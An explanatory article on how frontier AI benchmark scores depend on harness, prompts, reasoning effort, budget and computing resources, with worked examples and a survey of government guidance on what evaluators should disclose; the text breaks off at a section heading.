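# Publishing frontier AI benchmark results that others can verify and reproduce, and the part played by government evaluation institutes

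## What is a benchmark result, and what does it mean to reproduce one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that build AI models publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and buyers, journalists and governments use those scores to judge what the model can do and compare it with its rivals. The tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to hours of work at a computer's command line. The score is usually a single percentage, but it depends on a good deal of software and settings as well as on the model, and anyone who wants to check the score needs to know what those were. Conventions for recording these details are new. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible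 evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

### One task, from prompt to percentage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has evaluation software called Inspect. The Inspect *Tutorial* includes a complete run that is short enough to follow from start to finish. The task is a "capture the flag" exercise from computer security, in which the model has to find a secret string, the flag, somewhere on a Linux machine.

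The harness is the software around the model that poses the tasks, supplies tools, manages memory and collects answers. It starts the run by copying the files for the exercise into a container, an isolated environment in which the model can do no damage, and sending the model a prompt that describes the goal and the format of the flag. The model cannot run commands itself. It writes a command, the harness runs it in the container and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the conversation reaches its limit, which is 30 messages here. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the answer is correct. In this exercise, the grader is a very simple program that looks for the right flag in the submitted text. The harness records the prompts, outputs, tool calls and grading in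 a transcript, repeats the procedure for every task in the benchmark, and averages the marks (one for a success, zero for a failure) into a score.

One line of the example lets the model try again after a wrong submission, up to three times. A model that finds the flag on its third submission gets the same score as one that finds it on its first, so a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which happened.

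Graders differ a lot between benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, each task has an instruction, a container, a suite of tests and a reference solution that demonstrates a valid approach (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The grader runs the tests on the finished work. A simple program can't grade answers to a question like "How should I store passwords securely?", because people can phrase the right answer in many ways, so evaluators often use another model to grade them. In Inspect, the model under test grades its own answers to such questions unless the evaluator names a different grader.

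Together, the settings that can change a score make up the configuration:

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model version | Fixes which trained model answers; one product name can cover several. |
| Harness | Poses the tasks, carries out the model's tool calls, manages memory and collects answers. |
| Prompts | Tell the model what the task is and in what form to answer. |
| Tools | Let the model act, for example by running code or searching the web. |
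| Environment | Holds the files, programs and computing power available for the task. |
| Reasoning effort | Controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. |
| Sampling settings | Control how much chance enters the model's choice of words; the best known is temperature. |
| Budget | Caps the time, money, messages or tokens (word fragments) that an attempt may use. |
| Number of attempts | Sets how often the model tries each task, and goes with a rule for combining the tries. |
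| Grader | Decides whether an answer is correct. |

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) takes a dense paragraph to describe the setup for its tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It lists the model (qwen3.7-plus), the coding agent that drove it (Claude Code, version 2.1.211), a temperature of 1.0, two other sampling settings, a cap of 65,536 tokens, a limit of five hours per trial, and an average over three trials per task. Claude Code's command line does not expose every low-level setting, so the researchers placed a small relay program between the agent and the model to set the values.

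Before the marks can be averaged, somebody must decide which tasks to count in the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of a run of four tasks: one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash during scoring and one case in which the grading model returns something unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because only two tasks have a verdict. If the third task had instead crashed while the model was still working, and the evaluator had chosen to grade the unfinished work and it failed, the accuracy would be 1/3. Refusals and badly formatted answers stay in the denominator as zeros, which can push a score below what guessing would earn. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, found that three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which blind guessing earns 25%, because they had not put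 their answers in the required form.

### The same answers, three scores

A model's answers to the same task usually vary between attempts, so evaluators often run each task several times and need a rule for combining the results into one score. Single-attempt accuracy, often written pass@1, is the average share of attempts that succeed. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Majority voting grades only the most common answer among the k attempts; *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed it as a way to improve a model's answers.

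Take an invented benchmark of four arithmetic questions, with five attempts at each:

| Right answer | The model's five answers | Share right | Any right? | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12, 12, 9, 12, 12 | 4/5 | yes | 12 (right) |
| 30 | 30, 18, 30, 25, 40 | 2/5 | yes | 30 (right) |
| 7 | 5, 5, 7, 5, 8 | 1/5 | yes | 5 (wrong) |
| 64 | 32, 32, 16, 32, 32 | 0/5 | no | 32 (wrong) |
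| **Score** | | **35%** | **75%** | **50%** |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who asks the model once should expect 35%. The 75% applies to someone who can recognise the right answer among several attempts, which is realistic for a programmer with a good set of tests but not for most other people. Voting doesn't require that ability, but it does require correct answers to match each other. It therefore suits numerical answers better than code, because two working programs for the same job are seldom identical.

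"Majority" can also mean different things. The majority rule in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* is a vote over marks, whereas the example above used a vote over answers. With a vote over marks, the model fails the second question because three of the five marks are zeros, and its total falls to 25%. Inspect also offers a rule that requires all k attempts to succeed, under which this model scores 0%.

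Real gaps can be as wide. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested an early OpenAI programming model on 164 short problems. The model solved 37.7% with one sample per problem, and 77.5% with 100 samples when a problem counted as solved if any sample passed the tests. When the researchers instead picked one of the 100 without using the tests, by taking the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from extra samples therefore depended on using the tests to identify a correct one.

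Chen and colleagues also gave the formula that evaluators still use for pass@k. Run n attempts, at least k of them, and count the c that succeed. For one task, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. On the second question above, n is 5 and c is 2. Of the ten possible pairs of attempts, three contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 0.7. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64 and is biased. Averaged over all four questions, pass@2 comes to 52.5%, yet another score from the same twenty answers.

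The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains. The capture-the-flag agent's attempts are not independent, because it makes its second submission with the information that the first failed. Three submissions within one conversation are therefore not pass@3, although a table could easily give both the same label. The rule also affects which other settings work best. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts help when only one has to succeed.

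### Four things that "reproducing" can mean

Suppose a developer publishes a score of 65% and somebody sets out to reproduce it. The easiest way is to recompute it, by regrading the published transcripts or redoing the arithmetic on the published marks, with no new output from the model. UK AISI's *Tasks* describes an Inspect command that runs a new grader over a stored log. Recomputing can expose a faulty grader, an averaging error or tasks that somebody dropped without saying so. But it assumes the transcripts are genuine, and it cannot show whether the model would do as well again. Regrading also requires published transcripts. Epoch AI publishes them for most of its own runs, but for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it publishes only those for ten public questions.

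Rerunning the same configuration produces new answers. Inspect can save the settings of a finished run to a file, which another evaluator can use to start a new run. The new score will rarely equal the old one, but it reproduces the result if the difference is no larger than chance would produce. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists 66 tasks and three repeats for Terminal-Bench 4.0, or 198 trials. If ten more or ten fewer trials succeed by chance, the score moves by about five percentage points.

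A rerun must also use the same version of the benchmark. The team behind Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases so that a change in the first digit means the trials need to be run again. Version 4.0 is a different test from earlier versions. It got a new first digit because the team removed tasks that all the latest models solved five times out of five and changed the computing resources available to the agent. The team also fixed 19 tasks.

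Reproducing a result can also mean testing the broader claim behind the number. Most people care about whether a model is good at graduate-level science, not whether it gets 65% under one exact prompt. Testing that claim means deliberately changing the setup, with another harness, other prompts or fresh questions. If the result holds, this is better evidence than any rerun, because a quirk of the original setup cannot explain it. If it does not hold, the reason may be hard to find. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not trace the cause, because, it said, those who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. Without the original configuration, Epoch could not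 rerun Anthropic's test, but it did show that at least one reasonable way of asking the questions gave a score ten points lower.

A third-party check is defined by who does it. The outside organisation may recompute a score, rerun the same configuration, try a different one, or only read the developer's account and find nothing odd in it, so "verified" means little unless someone names the method. An independent result is a score that an outsider produces by running the benchmark from scratch. This removes the developer's interest in a high number, but it does not automatically confirm or refute the developer's own score, because a clumsy harness will produce a low number even when the outsider acts in good faith.

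To guard against this, the *Best Practice* guide, published jointly by the nine countries and the European Union that make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible advice, but a tester who keeps debugging until the results agree, and then stops, loses some of the independence that makes the check useful.

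### What closed models add to the difficulty

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model on servers it controls, and everyone else sends requests and receives replies. An evaluation of such a model cannot be repeated exactly. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, but the Network points out that outputs still vary, for instance because of how a provider groups requests for processing.

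The model may also change. A provider can alter its serving software, reduce the amount of text the model can take in, or store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. According to the Network, different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. An outsider who gets a lower score than the published one therefore often can't tell whether the setup or the service caused the difference. Once a provider withdraws a version, outsiders can no longer rerun it and can only recompute scores from old transcripts. Some models were never available to outsiders at all. Epoch AI, for example, has no results of its own for Google's PaLM or for other models that developers used only internally.

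Those transcripts may also be incomplete. An outsider records only what the provider's interface returns, which may omit the model's full reasoning or any intervention by a safety filter before the reply. The developer can see more, so even a third party's check is limited by the access the developer grants. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, remove several of these obstacles, but the Network regards faulty serving as a particular risk when evaluators host a model themselves.

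### Who publishes scores

Developers publish self-reported results, which come from running benchmarks on their own models. Benchmark owners write and maintain the tasks, and many also keep a public leaderboard. Independent testers such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run other companies' models under settings they choose themselves. Government institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), which is part of NIST, test models and write guidance for other evaluators. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on previously unseen data, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

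One organisation can hold several of these roles. Chen and colleagues, nearly all of them at OpenAI, introduced the model and the benchmark and reported the score in a single paper. Organisations also share tools. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations on Inspect, which is AISI's software, so a fault in Inspect could affect the results of both.

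## How much can the score change when the model stays the same?

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the same ARC-AGI-3 games: 62.7% and 99.9%. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, using a different harness for each.

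### Two harnesses for the same games

A game can take hundreds of moves, so the model's performance depends heavily on how much of its earlier thinking it still has at each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

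ARC Prize ran Astra under each harness at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
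| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Each headline figure is the best score under its harness, and the two come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at max effort to about 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens and a little over a quarter of the time with the Provider Adapter.

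ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the "apples-to-apples" one because models from every provider get the same minimal interface. Its testing policy now defines both conditions, and its leaderboard labels them, but people sometimes quote the scores without the labels. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after the launch, which The Next Web had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra was 62.7%.

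OpenAI had already argued for its own settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers wanted to know why Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games, and they found two causes in the official harness of the time. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once the total passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex use both settings, so OpenAI argues that the higher score better matches what users get. OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest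 in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra found an effect in the same direction.

The argument for a common harness is that a benchmark of general intelligence should measure the model, not the human ingenuity in the software around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6, running in a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game it knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a strong argument against harnesses written for particular games, but a much weaker one against retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no knowledge of any game.

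A better argument for the Standard harness is that it makes clear what is being compared. If each model runs with its own developer's features, a reader cannot tell whether the leader has the better model or the better system for managing memory. That may not matter to someone buying the whole product, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the models themselves are improving. ARC Prize also argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes.

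ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other small programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, and warns against comparing them with the human results because the human players had no such tools.

### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort moved Astra's score by 45 points under the Standard harness and by about three under the Provider Adapter. A single figure for how much reasoning effort adds to a score on this benchmark would therefore be misleading. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points, as The Next Web noted. A simpler explanation for the small range under the Provider Adapter is that scores so close to 100% have little room to rise.

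More reasoning effort did not always raise the score. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to none and 17.5% with effort set to low, so an evaluator who tried only those two settings would have concluded that reasoning lowers the score. ARC Prize does not explain the drop, and one score per setting is not enough to show whether it would happen again.

Under the Provider Adapter, the cost fell with each increase in reasoning effort, from $23,457 with none to $17,332 at the maximum. Perhaps a model that plans better needs fewer moves, and so fewer requests. Readers can't assume that the most expensive run used the most reasoning or got the best score.

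### Multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested how steady multiple-choice scores are, using 12 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from four established benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. The temperature stayed at zero, and only the way of asking the questions and reading the answers changed.

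In 24 of the 26 configurations, the model wrote its answer and a program read it. These combined six orders of the options with four prompt formats: letters with full stops, letters in parentheses, digits, and an explicit instruction to reply with the letter. The other two used likelihood scoring, the default in widely used evaluation software. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the text, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable option as the answer, so the model does not have to write one. Parupudi argues that an honest evaluator could defend any of the 26.

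The model gemma4-31b scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. Even the steadiest model, mixtral-8x7b, ranged from 48% to 66%. Parupudi took one configuration as the reference (letter labels, original order, written answers). On average, 85% of a model's correct answers in that configuration became wrong in at least one other.

The rankings also changed. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration, and eight reached the top three. Changing only the prompt's labels from letters to digits moved first place from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b, whatever the order of the options. Likelihood scoring put llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b at the top, though mixtral-8x7b had come eleventh under the reference configuration. A typical change of configuration reversed the order of about 29% of model pairs.

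Parupudi then looked for the questions responsible. A question is robust for a model if the model gets the same mark on it under all 26 configurations, and fragile otherwise. Parupudi compared the 11 pairs of neighbouring models in the reference ranking. On questions that were robust for both models, the two models had identical marks in five pairs and differed on a single question in four. In the other two pairs, the differences cancelled out. Fragile questions accounted for 95.7% of the gap between neighbours, on average.

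Fragile questions tend to be those that best separate strong models from weak ones. They are not simply the hard questions, since a question that a model always gets wrong counts as robust. The correlation is modest (0.28), but it matters when shortening a benchmark to save money, because people usually do that by keeping the questions that separate models best. The 100 questions that did so best were fragile for 96% of the models, compared with 85% for the whole set.

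The scoring method affected the results most. Parupudi varied one setting at a time from the reference and counted the questions that a model still got right under every variant. The average was 60% of the questions when only the order changed, 40% when only the prompt format changed, and 31% when only the scoring method changed, even though scoring had three variants and order had six.

The subtitle of the paper calls leaderboards "manufactured" by fragile questions, which goes further than the evidence. Each pair of neighbours had only 72 to 336 questions that were robust for both. A question that survives 26 configurations in two models is likely to be one that both find trivial or both find hopeless, and one would expect a tie on those even if one model really was better. The changes in ranking do not depend on this part of the argument, but they have limits too:

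- Likelihood scoring produced the lowest score in the study, and users of a chat model never meet it. Without those two configurations, only two models ever come first.
- Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers that the program could not read, so part of the swing may come from models that ignored the requested format.
- On the 679 TruthfulQA questions, the reference configuration always placed the right answer first. Leaving them out cuts the number of models that reach first place from four to three.

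Parupudi does not claim that effects of this size also occur with the strongest closed models, or on tasks where a model writes code or uses tools.

### Four coding agents on one tax case

Salapa (2026) took up that second kind of task in October with *kw-bench*. The benchmark imitates a job that tax specialists say takes a team several weeks. A fictional bicycle maker faces an audit, and the agent receives 62 megabytes of accounting exports from three generations of business software. The agent must reconstruct five years of value-added tax to the cent and produce spreadsheets, a correction file, a memo and a reusable program. The grader is a program that reads only the files in the output folder.

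Salapa gave the job to four coding agents, which are ready-made harnesses, and ran them all on the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, with a two-hour limit. Salapa also ran two of them on Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model.

| Harness | Who makes it | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | independent | 0.542 | not run |
| micro-cc | Salapa | 0.528 | 0.9986 |
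| Codex | OpenAI | 0.00 | not run |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 0.00 | 1.000 |

The transcripts show how Claude Code could score zero with one model and full marks with another. Claude Code opens PDF files as page images, which suits Anthropic's models, but DeepSeek could not use the images over this connection. Claude Code also returned far more tool output to the model than the independent harnesses did, with 6.78 million characters over the run compared with 291,000 in OpenCode. The agent was still listing files after 94 minutes.

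Codex scored zero even though it did part of the job well. It matched the filed tax returns to the company's books to the cent, an important step that no other DeepSeek run completed, and it wrote a program that classified some of the invoices correctly. But when time ran out, the output folder contained none of the required documents. The zero was therefore due to the deadline and the grading rule as well as the harness, and the score might have been very different with more time.

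Every figure in the table comes from a single run on a single task. Salapa built one of the four harnesses and improved it while developing the benchmark, for example by adding a general instruction to review the work before finishing. Salapa discloses this and says that none of the changes was specific to the task. Codex and Claude Code needed special settings to run properly on a model they did not recognise, and other reasonable settings could have given different results. The experiment is decent evidence that a harness can make the difference between half marks and zero, but poor evidence of how often that happens.

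Salapa concludes that the harness decides the outcome "below the frontier", meaning for models weaker than the best. But both Opus runs were nearly perfect, so the test could not show a difference between the two harnesses. Astra was among the strongest models available in September, and the choice of harness still changed its ARC-AGI-3 score by at least 36 points.

### Budget and number of attempts

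FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 mathematical problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős that were all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. In the official runs, each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, scoring 3%, and the others solved none.

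Epoch then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list what each solution cost:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
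| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126, the two from the official run, every time. Solutions to the other three each cost more than $300, and at least one attempt at each of those problems failed, so the extra solutions needed a bigger budget and some luck. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, against about $20,000 for the official run. Another 56 problems went unsolved in 172 attempts. Epoch says that the five solutions are not a benchmark score, and they are not pass@k either, because budgets, setups and the number of tries varied from problem to problem.

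Even with a fixed budget, the score depends on how the evaluator calculates costs. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time of the run, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and removed a solution to problem 1 because it had cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. The score would have been 4% if they had kept it. They admit that the correction is imperfect, because the agent can see how much money it has left and paces its work accordingly.

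A smaller budget would have changed the score more. The two solutions in the official run cost $218 and $247, so if Epoch had stopped those same attempts at $200, Astra would have scored zero, like the other four models.

A model can get the same score twice while solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of an older model, GPT-5 Pro, on 48 very hard problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but only four were the same. Counting every problem it solved in at least one run gives eight, or 17%. One run used OpenAI's web app and the other used Epoch's own harness, so the difference may not be due to chance alone.

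Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by somebody, with or without AI, by October 29, but only solutions from the official runs count towards a model's score.

### Memory and time limits

When a model writes and runs programs, the computer it works on can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) begins with a mismatch between Anthropic's own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and those on the official leaderboard. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

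Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap. Removing the cap raised the score by six percentage points. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut container crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose faster than crashes fell, because the agent could install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory, and so solve tasks it could not solve before.

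The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks that need less computing power. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it did not rigorously test other companies' models. Its staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service slows down when it is busy, though they did not measure this.

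Faulty tasks can go unnoticed in the same way. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks for version 2.1, and several that no model had ever solved then proved solvable. Some of the largest score gains were on tasks whose resources had not matched the work required, though other repairs also contributed.

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then choosing limits that did not affect the final results. These included a flat eight hours per task. The strongest models now rarely run out of time, but Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and it also hit the cap on output length. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The team says that a setting that allows longer outputs, which it had not switched on, might have helped.

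### Which effects can reverse a ranking?

A setting that lifts every model equally leaves the order alone, however large the lift. A ranking changes when the setting helps one model more than another, or when the models ran under different settings in the first place. Parupudi's data allow a direct check of the first case, because all 12 models went through the same 26 configurations. These are six of the 11 neighbouring pairs:

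| Higher model | Lower model | Gap under the reference (points) | Configurations that reversed the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-12b | qwen3-14b | 0.1 | 21 of 26 |
| llama3.1-8b | mixtral-8x7b | 1.3 | 19 of 26 |
| gemma4-31b | llama3.3-70b | 4.8 | 8 of 26 |
| qwen3-32b | qwen3-4b | 5.2 | 1 of 26 |
| gemma4-e4b | llama3.1-8b | 5.8 | 8 of 26 |
| mixtral-8x7b | llama3.2-3b | 8.2 | 0 of 26 |

A lead of about one point means almost nothing here. But a 5.8-point lead was much less secure than a 5.2-point one, so the size of a lead is a poor guide to how secure it is unless we also know how each model's score changes with the prompt and scoring method.

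Computing resources have a smaller effect, but the top entries on a coding leaderboard are often only a few points apart. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead below three points on such benchmarks until they know that the setups matched, and ordinary sampling error adds further uncertainty. Even on identical machines, the memory limit can affect which model scores higher, because models work in different ways. In one Terminal-Bench task on statistical modelling, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages and run out of memory if the limit is tight. Others write the mathematics from scratch and complete the task within the same limit, but a generous limit removes their advantage.

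Differences in harness and reasoning effort between models can reverse much larger leads. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 62.7% to 7.8% when both use the Standard harness. But Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings, while Astra scored 17.5% at low effort under the Standard harness on the games that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard. Comparing only those two scores would put Sol, the older model, well above Astra. The public games seem to be somewhat easier, but Sol's scores on the two sets under the official harness were only about five points apart, which is too little to explain the difference. None of the changes in these experiments brought Sol close to Astra's 62.7%.

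## What should be disclosed with a score, and how often is it?

Readers can allow for differences in harness, reasoning effort or budget only if the publisher states them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software repair benchmark. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code. They learned that the harnesses differed, but they still didn't know which score to cite. One report had used the official harness, but its version was hard to establish because the version label had since changed.

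### What the guidance asks for

US CAISI wrote the most detailed American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, which NIST released as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31. The guidance is voluntary and applies to language models and agents. Its three sections cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The best practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July still cited the initial draft.

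Some commenters wanted the draft to go further. Researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not a sufficient objective and asked NIST to give reliability equal weight. This affects what evaluators should disclose, because an average score of 60% could come from a model that always solves the same 60% of tasks or from one that solves each task 60% of the time.

The Network's document is for third-party evaluators and mostly covers what to record during the work. It lists the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompts, the sampling settings and the grading rules. Evaluators should also note whether the developer's safeguards were on and how they combined repeated attempts. If a model does the grading, they should keep its transcripts as well as those of the model under test. They should label each transcript as debugging,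 development or final run, which makes it harder to present a lucky trial run as the result.

The Network explicitly asks evaluators to report a few items with the score, including reasoning effort and statistical uncertainty. It asks them only to document or keep much of the rest, not to publish it. It also leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

The Canadian institute, Canada's counterpart to AISI, took up publication and interpretation in its contribution to a series of posts by Network members, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (AAIMES is the Network's own abbreviation). The post addresses evaluators of every kind, including developers. It proposes that evaluators disclose at least five things:

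- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent
- the method, including the data, the metric and the grader
- the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and other limits on what the result means
- any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer

On the second item, the post says that if a model grades the answers, readers need to know its version, its prompt and how far people checked its marking. They also need to know when the questions were written. The right answer to "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" changes, so a model could lose a mark for giving the current answer.

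The Canadian institute illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which estimates how the score would vary with other questions of the same kind, runs from 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers may be no better, the institute concludes, because the two models' intervals overlap. Overlap is a crude test when both models answer the same questions, but the conclusion holds here. Even if the second model got the same 83 questions right plus four more, the difference could be due to chance, because when two equally good models differ on four questions, one of them gets all four right one time in eight.

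The Canadian post also gives the fullest advice on what to withhold. It says evaluators should not publish questions that contain dangerous chemical, biological or cyber information, methods for getting round a model's safeguards, or so much of a test set that developers could train on it. They can instead describe how they built and checked the data, or give made-up examples. They can give more detail to governments and other trusted bodies, and the developer may need all of it to fix a weakness. This is reasonable, but it leaves the public unable to check much of what evaluators report about the most sensitive tests.

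All three documents say that an evaluator should state the purpose, method and configuration of an evaluation. They differ mainly in scope. The Network leaves out agent evaluations and refers readers to NIST's draft and other guides for them, although many of its recommendations also apply to agents. The Canadian principles apply to any type of evaluation but are less specific about settings. The Canadian post also links to a report template by US CAISI and expects such templates to become more common, but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming. NIST also has a wider documentation project, whose first draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July.

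### Identical prompts, or the best prompt for each model?

The Network says that every model should always be graded with the same criteria and by the same grader, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in grading. It says that prompts and settings, however, should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. If the evaluator wants to know what a model is capable of, each model should get a prompt and settings that work for it, since a poorly suited prompt shows little of what the model can do.

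Under this rule, both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores are legitimate, as long as each keeps the label of its harness.

The Canadian institute does not choose between fixed and tuned settings, and asks only that evaluators give enough detail for others to repeat the test or relate it to their own use. US CAISI, part of NIST, suggests in its advice on agent evaluations that each benchmark should have standard expectations about what agents may and may not do, partly because this makes results easier to compare. Evaluators could follow this advice and still tune their prompts, for example by forbidding internet access for every model but wording the instructions differently for each.

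Tuning effort may also be unequal. A developer might spend weeks finding the best prompt for its own model and an hour on a rival's, then truthfully report that both got tuned prompts. To address this, the Network says evaluators should record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the score, and should keep a list of the settings they discarded. Readers with that list can at least see how much work each model received.

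Evaluators can also tune too closely to the test. If they try 20 prompts on the same questions and report the best score, some of the gain is luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes and recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported score.

This is sound for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but it has drawbacks for many agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so the final group would contain 13 to 20 of them, and each task would move the score by five to eight points. The score would also cover only part of the benchmark, so others could not compare it with their scores on the whole. The Network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more. For a small benchmark, tuning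 on tasks from elsewhere seems better.

### A complete record for one agent run

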